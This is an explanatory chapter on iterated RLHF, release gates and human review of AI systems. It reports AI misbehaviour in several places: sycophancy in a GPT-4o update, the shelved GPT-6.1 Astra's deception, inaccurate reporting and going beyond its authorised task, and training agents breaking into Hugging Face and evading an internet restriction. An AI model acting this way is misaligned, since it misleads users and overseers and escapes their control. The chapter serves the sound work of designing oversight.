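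Meta released eight of the versions to the public and tested each for seven days on randomly chosen users. Seven of them raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Over the project, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. So a company can keep such a cycle going for well over a year and improve what it is aiming for. But Meta was aiming for engagement, which is itself a proxy metric, and it had no parallel series of models trained on old judgements. No 2026 study seems to follow human judges over several rounds and test whether asking again reduces metric drift.

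### When repeated retraining settles down

Each new version of a system also changes the data that the next version learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the results.

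Write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear when that model is in use. Retraining picks the θ that has the lowest average loss (error) on the data from the last version. A model is stable if retraining on its own data gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

- **ε** limits how far the data move when θ moves by one unit.
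- **β** limits how strongly a change in the data or in θ can alter the slope of the loss.
- **γ** measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model for a given set of data.

The model's influence on the data must be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

Suppose a feed predicts what percentage of its readers want local news and shows local news accordingly. Readers get used to what they see, so the percentage who want it becomes 20 plus half of the last prediction. With half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so each round halves the prediction's distance from the stable point of 40. A first prediction of 80 becomes 60, 50, 45 and then 42.5, and is within one percentage point of 40 after six rounds. With a factor of 0.9 and the same starting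 distance, that would take 36 rounds.

Without the condition, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 for ever. A traffic app that sends every driver to the road that was clear an hour ago would have a similar problem. When each round provides only a limited sample, the guarantee requires a stricter condition, that ε be below γ/2β, and retraining ends near the stable point instead of reaching it.

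*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats the warning that there is no guarantee if any of the assumptions fails. Wolf and colleagues say that one generally does fail in iterated RLHF, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the system trained against it. In the earlier example of answers A and B, with the weak penalty of 0.1, if A went from half a point ahead of B to half a point behind, its share of the outputs would fall from 99% to 1%. Designers can therefore use the theory to learn what to watch for, but they can't rely on its guarantee for a language model.

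Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterated RLHF* how new rounds can make matters worse. In their simulations, the system exploited errors in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforced those errors. This was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent what the judge wanted. They propose adjusting an answer's score according to how the reward model's predictions changed between its last two versions. In a small test, an AI judge compared a language model with 1 billion parameters trained this way against the standard version. The gain was modest, with the new version giving the better answer to 242 questions, the standard version to 201, and 374 ties.

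Retraining can also converge to the worst model available, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows with a constructed example. In one version, each retraining multiplies the parameter θ by 0.75, which moves it towards 0. The loss that the model actually incurs is −0.25θ², which is highest, and therefore worst, at 0.

| Round | θ | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | −16 |
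| 1 | 6 | −9 |
| 2 | 4.5 | −5.1 |
| 3 | 3.4 | −2.8 |

Each retraining finds the best model for the data it has, but increases the actual loss. Retraining treats the data as fixed, so it misses that a larger θ would move the data in a favourable direction. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas make sense elsewhere. In the local-news example, stability at 40% means only that the feed correctly predicts its readers' tastes after helping to form them. A team whose model no longer changes between rounds still needs a held-out panel to judge whether the result is good.

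### Choosing a schedule or a trigger

A fixed schedule is simple, and a team under pressure can't easily put it off. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that Anthropic and Meta typically repeated the cycle about once a week in their early work on chatbots. But checks have to keep pace with the optimiser, as the feed model showed, and a fixed schedule ignores how much the system has changed. A team may ask people about a system that has barely changed, then let a faster optimiser run well past the range in which its reward model works.

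A trigger starts a new round when something measurable happens. One possible trigger is the system's distance from the version whose outputs people last judged. Gao and colleagues found that the peak came at consistent distances within one method of optimisation but not across methods, so each method needs its own limit. They also warn that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour a lot without adding much distance.

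A direct test of the reward model is therefore the better trigger. Every week, people could compare 200 randomly chosen pairs of current outputs, and the team would count how often the reward model predicts their choice. If it was right 72% of the time when new, a result between about 66% and 78% could easily differ from 72% by chance, but a fall to 60% would justify a full round. The team can also set a maximum time between rounds, in case the weekly sample misses something rare. It should also start a round after a shock, such as the arrival of a new group of users or a crisis in the news.

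### How much old data to keep

The experiments support keeping every judgement if only the system has changed, but if people's aims have changed, training on old judgements gives the system the wrong standard. The team can check which has happened by having people judge a sample of old pairs again, but it should first measure how often the same person gives a different answer within a few days. If 10% of answers change within days and 12% after six months, the old data is probably still good. If 30% change after six months, the team should retire the affected judgements or collect them again.

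A very large set of old comparisons can also outweigh the new ones. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the developers of Llama 2 began with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout. If a team with such a set added 50,000 new comparisons, the new ones would make up only 3% of the total. The team could give the new comparisons more weight. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old data so that answers count for more if the current system would be likely to give them. Their method beat standard RLHF on summaries and chat without any new judgements. Reweighting can help a team with a limited budget, but it cannot show what people think of a kind of output that nobody has judged, such as the answer with fifteen side effects.

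### When to roll back

The team should save each round's system, reward model and judgements, and have people compare the new version's outputs with those of the last good version on the same requests. If people prefer the older version's outputs, Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that training the new version further against a better reward model is unlikely to help. It is safer to return to the original model, or to a version from before the decline, and train again with the new judgements included, because they cover the outputs that went wrong.

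Rolling back can require weaker evidence than going ahead, because an unnecessary restart wastes computing time, whereas a badly overoptimised version may spoil every round that builds on it. The balance depends on scale. Four rounds took Wolf and colleagues about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, but restarting a large commercial model is a serious expense. Smaller steps reduce the need for restarts. Nie and colleagues describe choosing steps large enough to make progress but small enough to avoid overfitting.

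Restoring the old model may not restore the old situation. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model produces the same data whenever it is in use, but readers who have spent six months with a different feed may have new habits, and some of those who disliked it will have left. The team should collect a fresh sample of judgements on the restored version before it trusts the old reward model again.

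## Reviewing cases and releases, with the power to stop them

A rollback repairs a bad release after people have used it. Reviewers can prevent the release, but only if they notice the fault in time and the effect of their objection is set in advance. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the company launched it anyway.

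### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made its model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports, including one that the model praised someone who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

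The update combined changes to the model's use of user feedback, its memory of past conversations and the age of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. (A later section covers why users reward flattery.) OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but calls this an early assessment.

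Small changes can add up to a problem even if each one is soundly tested on its own. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the difference by 0.4 points in favour of the flattering answer. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.6 points, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. Reviewers therefore have to examine the combined version.

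OpenAI did examine it, in four main ways:

- **Offline evaluations**, which run the model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good.
- **An A/B test** gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.
- **Safety evaluations** had the power to block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model at length, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

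None of these checks specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for a while. The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model on.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' judgement. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and they changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

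Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. Almost all of them looked good, and researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. He also partly defends OpenAI, because models often seem slightly odd and it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. A company that cancelled every launch that made somebody uneasy would release very little.

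### From advice to a gate

The testers' judgement was external input, because no rule determined what would happen if they objected. OpenAI has since promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Qualitative signs of deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. The company also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planning an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback.

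If OpenAI keeps this promise, the testers' judgement can stop a release. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes. It also asked who was accountable for authorising the update, which OpenAI didn't disclose in its account.

A gate can also exist on paper and fail in practice. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes building an approval queue for decisions that an AI agent was not allowed to make. An audit later found that some scripts bypassed the queue whenever a component was missing. Jarmak recommends checking a gate against four conditions from a 2024 framework by Sterz and colleagues:

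- The reviewer can stop or change the action.
- The reviewer can get the necessary evidence before the action takes effect.
- The reviewer can decide freely, without a forced default or an impossible deadline.
- The reviewer understands the job and intends to do it.

GPT-4o's testers could examine the model but couldn't stop its release. A team can test whether its reviewer has that power by putting a version with a known fault through the release process, in an isolated environment, and having the reviewer reject it. If the version can still be released by any route, the reviewer doesn't have the power to stop it. The team should repeat the test with parts of the process switched off, since that is how Jarmak's queue failed.

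There is little evidence that human gates work. Jarmak found no strong study of them, and cites Green (2022), who compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies assigned to them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite decision in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor':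 OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not name.

The model had also improved by becoming less likely to slack off on difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its limits. Test results can't determine that choice, so people must have judged how much unauthorised behaviour to accept in exchange for the extra persistence.

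Human judgement therefore played some part, but it is unclear from the press reports who made the decision, whether OpenAI had set a pass mark beforehand or whether any tester had a veto. The evidence described in the reports comes from evaluations rather than testers' impressions. The case shows that OpenAI will block a launch over a model's behaviour, but not that the unease GPT-4o's testers felt would now be enough to block one.

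OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the decision to shelve GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The new model may still report its work much better than GPT-6.1 did, but the press reports give no scores for GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem or accepted some of it. They could tell if OpenAI had published a pass mark in advance.

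Some gates have to come before release, because agents can do damage during training. After its agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. In September an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access. Mint reports that a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the run. Unless an alert pauses the system automatically, the system keeps acting while people decide what to do.

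### Which cases go to a person

Release decisions are rare enough for people to review every one. But a running system may produce millions of outputs a day, so designers have to choose which ones get a contextual review. There are four useful ways to choose them, each with a weakness.

| Route | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Estimating how common faults are, including unsuspected ones | Very rare faults |
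| Uncertain cases, such as those where two models disagree | Finding cases where a human verdict is likely to change the result | Mistakes that the models make confidently |
| Complaints | Learning about harm that the metric doesn't measure | Harm that people don't notice or report |
| Irreversible actions | Preventing mistakes that nobody can undo | Harm that builds up through many small actions |

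Irreversible actions need approval before they happen, however good the system's record on other tasks. Hundreds of successful service restarts, for example, would be no evidence that an agent deletes the right files. Jarmak lets agents restart a service without approval, but requires confirmation each time before they delete files recursively or remove a code branch.

Sending people only the suspicious cases uses their time well. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) on catching covert misbehaviour by AI agents. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this approach improved detection by about 15% compared with spreading human attention over everything. But even that rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions, so a team should work out how many cases people would have to review before setting the monitor's sensitivity.

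A team that reviews only flagged cases will not learn what the flagging misses. Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 contain a fault. An automatic filter flags 2,000 cases, including 400 of the faulty ones. The other 600 faults are among the 98,000 cases that nobody reads. Engineers then fix the kinds of fault that reviewers report, and the number of flagged faults falls from 400 to 100. The team would see a 75% improvement, although the total has fallen by only 30%, from 1,000 to 700. If the hidden faults had meanwhile grown from 600 to 900, the team would see the same improvement even though the total was still 1,000.

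This is metric drift in the review process itself, and the remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of them and find 7 faults, and are known to catch 60% of the faults in the cases they read. The sample then probably contains about 11.7 faults, which implies roughly 570 among all 98,000 unflagged cases. With only 7 findings, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 230 to 1,180. Even so, the team would know that the filter misses a large share of the faults.

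### How many cases to review

The number of cases depends on how common the fault is and on the reviewers' hit rate, the share of real faults that they notice. (The next section explains how to measure and raise it.) If a fault is present in a share *p* of cases and the hit rate is *h*, each random case has a chance *ph* of producing a finding. The chance of at least one finding in *n* cases is

1 − (1 − *ph*)^*n*

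To have a 95% chance of catching a fault at least once, reviewers need to check a random sample of *n* cases, where *n* is at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *ph*), rounded up. Here *p* is the share of cases with the fault, and *h* is the hit rate, the share of those cases in which reviewers catch it. If 1% of cases have the fault, reviewers who miss nothing need to check 299 cases, while reviewers with a hit rate of 60% need to check 498.

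| Share of cases with the fault | Cases needed, hit rate 100% | Cases needed, hit rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

If a fault affects 1% of cases and reviewers notice it in 60% of the affected cases they review, a team that assumed perfect reviewers and stopped at 299 cases would have only an 83% chance of finding it.

Reading new cases is a more efficient way to find a fault than having a second person read the same ones. Two independent reviewers who each notice 60% of faults would together notice 84%, so they would need only 356 cases, but that takes 712 readings, compared with 498 if each case is read once. Double reading is still useful for checking the reviewers.

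Reviewers can find a fault far more efficiently by sampling where it is concentrated. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's conversations are about health, and a fault occurs in a fifth of those and nowhere else, so that it affects 1% of all conversations. If reviewers recognise the fault in 60% of the cases where it occurs, they need a random sample of 498 conversations for a 95% chance of finding it, but only 24 if they sample health conversations alone. OpenAI said that at the time of the GPT-4o update it had not focused on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A separate sample of those conversations might have revealed the problem with little reviewing, though someone would have had to think of taking it.

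The formula assumes independent cases, so a hundred messages from one conversation provide much less information than a hundred messages from different people. It also gives only the chance of finding one example. A clean sample of 498 makes a fault rate of 1% or more unlikely, but a rarer fault can still harm many people. Georgetown Law cites OpenAI's estimate that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A fault that affected one in 1,000 of them would reach 500,000 people, and a review of 498 cases with a 60% hit rate would have only a 26% chance of finding it.

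### What reviewers see and who decides

A reviewer needs enough context to recognise a fault that the score doesn't show. For a chatbot, that means the earlier conversation and, if the operator knows it, what the user did next, with identifying details removed. The reply "trust your instincts" looks harmless until the reviewer reads that the user plans to stop taking a prescribed medicine.

Reviewers of an agent's planned action need evidence they can check as well as an explanation. Jarmak gives the example of a database change. The agent can explain at length why the change is safe, but a reviewer learns more from a rehearsal on representative data that includes undoing the change. Each request for a decision should include what is at stake, a question the reviewer can answer in one line, the options, and the reason the system can't decide for itself.

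The reviewer must be able to approve the action, narrow it, reject it or ask for more evidence. While the reviewer decides, the system should pause the action and anything that depends on it, but unrelated work can continue. If someone alters the action after approval, it needs approval again, because otherwise the system may carry out a change the reviewer didn't approve.

Reviewers will sometimes disagree with each other or with the product team. The designers should name in advance one person to settle these disputes, and that person should not be responsible for meeting the launch date. They should set a deadline for the decision and agree on what happens if none is made by then. For an irreversible action, the safe default is to refuse. For a small change that engineers can undo in minutes, it may be reasonable to go ahead with a limited number of users. The record should include the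 losing side's reasons.

### From one case to the metric

If reviewers only correct the cases they see, the optimiser will keep producing more of the same fault. Consider the teenager from the first section whose feed filled up with diet videos. A specialist finds that 40 of the 60 videos shown in a week were about dieting. Each one was acceptable individually, so a check on single videos would never have found the problem. The team could then take these steps:

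1. Change the teenager's feed.
2. Search for other young users with a similar pattern, to learn whether the case is a fluke.
3. Work out what the metric failed to measure, which here is the share of a week's videos on one sensitive subject.
4. Add that measure to the ranking score or set a hard limit on it.
5. Test the new version on past cases, including some that nobody used to design the change.
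6. Continue to sample young users' feeds at random, because the new measure is also a proxy.

The second step matters because changing the metric after every unusual case would soon fill it with exceptions. If the pattern is common, the team should also ask why earlier reviews missed it. OpenAI followed part of this sequence after the GPT-4o rollback, when it went beyond correcting that model and added sycophancy tests for later ones.

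### Complaints and appeals

Affected people can find faults that reviewers would never think to look for. A system that makes decisions about people needs a complaints process, where they can report a problem, and an appeals process, where they can ask someone to change a decision, such as the removal of a post or the refusal of a loan.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 for voluntary use, contains several provisions on this:

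- **Govern 5.1** calls for policies to collect, consider, prioritise and integrate feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system.
- **Govern 5.2** asks for a mechanism by which the team regularly builds adjudicated feedback, meaning feedback that someone has assessed, into the system's design.
- **Measure 3.3** calls for processes through which users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes. It asks organisations to integrate these processes into their evaluation metrics.
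- **Manage 4.1** includes user input, appeal and override in the plan for monitoring a system after deployment.

Measure 3.3 is the most useful of these for an optimisation loop because it connects appeals to the metric. Without that connection, an organisation could settle each appeal and leave the system unchanged. But the framework sets no deadline for answering appeals and doesn't require an upheld appeal to change anything, so a company could follow it and still treat complaints as external to the system. To make human judgement on appeals part of the system, designers could adopt a rule such as "ten upheld appeals with the same cause in a month stop the next release until someone has dealt with that cause".

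People can appeal only if they know about the decision and the reasons for it. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had notified users who received the flattering GPT-4o replies that it later considered a safety concern. Users who enjoyed the flattery had little reason to complain, so OpenAI would have had to contact them first. Appeals should also be open to people without an account, such as someone falsely accused of a crime in a widely shared post. Whoever hears an appeal must have the power to reverse the original decision and should not be the person who made it.

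Appeals are a poor measure of how often a system is wrong. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 appeal and 20 of them win. The lender can infer little from that 40% success rate about the other 950, who may have had weaker cases or may not have known they could appeal. It should review a random sample of those refusals too, for the same reason it should review unflagged cases.

### What a veto costs

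The most obvious drawback is delay. The 50 days between the decision on GPT-6.1 and the release of GPT-6.2 give some idea of how long a delay can be, although OpenAI was also improving the model in that time. Delay can also do harm if the blocked release contains a fix. Jarmak recommends an emergency bypass that records who used it, why and what must happen afterwards.

Reviewers will also block sound releases. Suppose 10 of every 100 releases have a serious fault, and reviewers block 60% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. They will stop 6 faulty releases and 18 sound ones, which is four holds for each faulty release caught. This is worthwhile if a faulty release does more than four times as much damage as a hold. A three-day hold would probably be worthwhile for a chatbot update, but it would not be for a minor change to button colours.

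Reviewers have biases, and they may all share the same ones. OpenAI's expert testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well. Lambert suggests that many people in leading laboratories use specially written prompts or different model versions, so their experience is unlike an average user's. Adding ordinary users as reviewers would help. In a study of pathologists' work that Jarmak cites, time pressure did not make people accept wrong computer advice more often, but it made the resulting errors more severe. The evening before a launch is therefore a bad time for a review that needs careful judgement.

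The hardest objection to answer is that a veto lets reviewers impose their taste. OpenAI describes its expert testing as partly a matter of "judgment and taste", and Lambert wonders whether the withdrawn GPT-4o might have been a far better assistant for most purposes. But requiring reviewers to prove their case before stopping anything would not have prevented the April 2025 release, because the testers could not yet say exactly what was wrong. People often work out their criteria only by looking at outputs, as the developers who used EvalGen did.

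Designers can separate a short hold from a lasting block. Any qualified reviewer could stop a release for, say, three days because of unease alone. The reviewer would then compare 40 unlabelled pairs of answers, each with one from the old version and one from the new, and say which was new. Guessing would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time, so a score that high suggests a real difference. Other people, including some likely to be affected, would then judge whether the difference is a fault or a matter of style. A longer block would require a description of the behaviour, several examples and a reason that refers to the system's stated purpose. Reviewers of GPT-4o could have cited the Model Spec, which already explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

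## Keeping reviewers able to judge

A reviewer with the power to stop a release can still look at a fault and approve it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that people overseeing a coding agent left 43 of 71 hidden faults in place and usually felt confident that the code was right. Designers therefore have to protect and measure reviewers' judgement, just as they check every other part of the loop.

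### How reviewers fail

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of checking independently. A moderator makes an omission error by overlooking a dangerous post because the filter didn't flag it, and a commission error by deleting a harmless post because the filter flagged it.

People who see the system's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it, an effect called anchoring. Suppose a moderator would have rated a post 3 out of 10 for harm, but sees the system's rating of 7 and settles on 5. Her rating now partly repeats the system's, so it is less useful as a check.

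Reviewers tire when they have to approve actions repeatedly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Reviewers can also gradually lose skill when they stop doing the work themselves. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how a machine takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to step in when it fails, but the operator then gets too little practice to do that well. For example, a pharmacist who only approves a chatbot's answers about medicines may become worse at spotting a wrong dose than she was when she wrote the answers herself.

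Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes algorithm aversion, where people ignore a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes. A remedy that only makes reviewers more suspicious may therefore lead them to miss fewer faults but raise more false alarms.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

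Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone later repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which drew on 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis.

| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people on average, but the better of the two, person or AI, would have done better still alone. AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so it is reassuring that the results agree with those of the earlier analysis, which people carried out.

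The average hides an important difference. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both of its members when people were better than the AI at the task (+0.46), and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One set of experiments shows the contrast clearly, because the AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
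| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Adding a person increased the AI's mistakes from 270 to 310 per 1,000 hotel reviews, but cut them from 270 to 100 per 1,000 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, which would explain both results.

The type of work mattered too. Human-AI combinations showed a loss when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) and a gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), although the gain could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is also how most approval gates work. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI had divided the work, but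 the experiments also differed in other ways, so the division may not be the cause.

Designers can apply this by testing human reviewers and the system separately before deciding who has the final say. If the system is better at spotting fake reviews, a person should not overrule it on individual reviews, but could still judge whether the site removes too many honest complaints. The experiments scored performance on measures the researchers had already chosen, so they provide little evidence about how well people notice harm that a metric leaves out, which is the main reason to have people in an optimisation loop.

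### Call workers and a faulty risk score

The most encouraging evidence about reviewers comes from a computer error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers on a child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored the risk in each report from 1 to 20. The tool labelled some high-risk reports as mandatory investigations, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. But a glitch made the tool read some records as zero, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong.

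De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. Workers investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given that label by mistake.

Workers did better when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They also seem to have chosen well, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports they screened in, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were less good at recognising scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

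The workers had two advantages that many reviewers lack. They had information from the call itself and could look up the original records, where the data was correct, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped, but could not test this because they were studying past decisions. Workers trained after the tool arrived might do worse, as Bainbridge's argument implies.

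Many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study included fewer serious errors than it might seem. The "right" score was the tool's own output from correct data. The study therefore shows that people can catch a faulty calculation, but not that they would notice if the model measured the wrong thing.

### Oversight that protects a bad system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green acknowledges the Allegheny study but argues that most research supports a much less hopeful conclusion. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. US judges often override risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. They are also often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score.

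He is also sceptical of the usual remedies. In the studies he cites, automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Explanations could make people trust wrong recommendations more.

Green's second criticism is that a rule requiring human oversight can make a flawed system seem safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. Green argues that if the court didn't trust the score, it should have barred its use until the score improved. Oversight rules can also shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the employee who approved its output, who may have had little power to change it.

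Green supports the second criticism with argument and individual cases, but he doesn't measure how often oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems. He also limits his critique to people who oversee individual decisions as an algorithm makes them, so it doesn't cover people who set an objective or approve a release.

His alternative is institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

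### What people do when they supervise agents

Dissanayake and colleagues tested oversight by having 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python each complete six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a silent fault that passed the checks in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent before handing in the result.

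| Situation | Silent faults resolved |
|---|---|
| First round of three tasks | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Second round, after seeing the first results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Immediately after a task with a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After a visible failure and then a correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) |

A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. The last row covers six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The improvement in the second round is more useful to designers because it followed feedback. Practice may explain some of that improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

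Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that they had missed a silent fault. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, and seeing their earlier mistakes barely changed this. The time they spent on a task was more informative. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the fault after finding it.

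Beginners resolved 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A team choosing reviewers should therefore look for knowledge of the work itself rather than frequent use of agents.

Usage data show how people supervise agents in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Careful users could approve that many, because most requests may have been harmless. At that rate, users reject 70 of every 1,000 requests. If 10 of the 1,000 are dangerous, the 70 rejected could include all of them or none.

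According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking every step and learned to watch for trouble instead. Or careful users may have been more likely to keep using the product for 750 sessions.

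Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result, so a count of approvals would miss most of their oversight. Human help can also improve an agent's work, as it did in an experiment by Shao and colleagues cited in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026).

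In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans, so that a classifier screens actions and users see fewer permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off these requests or clicked "don't ask again" for command-line actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. In the company's tests, people caught a disguised dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode caught 89%.

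Anthropic also reports serious unintended harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Anthropic sells the product these figures support, and users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Even so, the test result is a strong reason not to rely on repeated approval requests as the only safeguard.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with use. Agents produce plans, explanations and actions faster than a person can review them. The person starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. With less practice at the underlying work, the person then becomes less able to notice when a shortcut has failed. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". (They add that training a system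 on careless approvals can make matters worse, which the next section takes up.)

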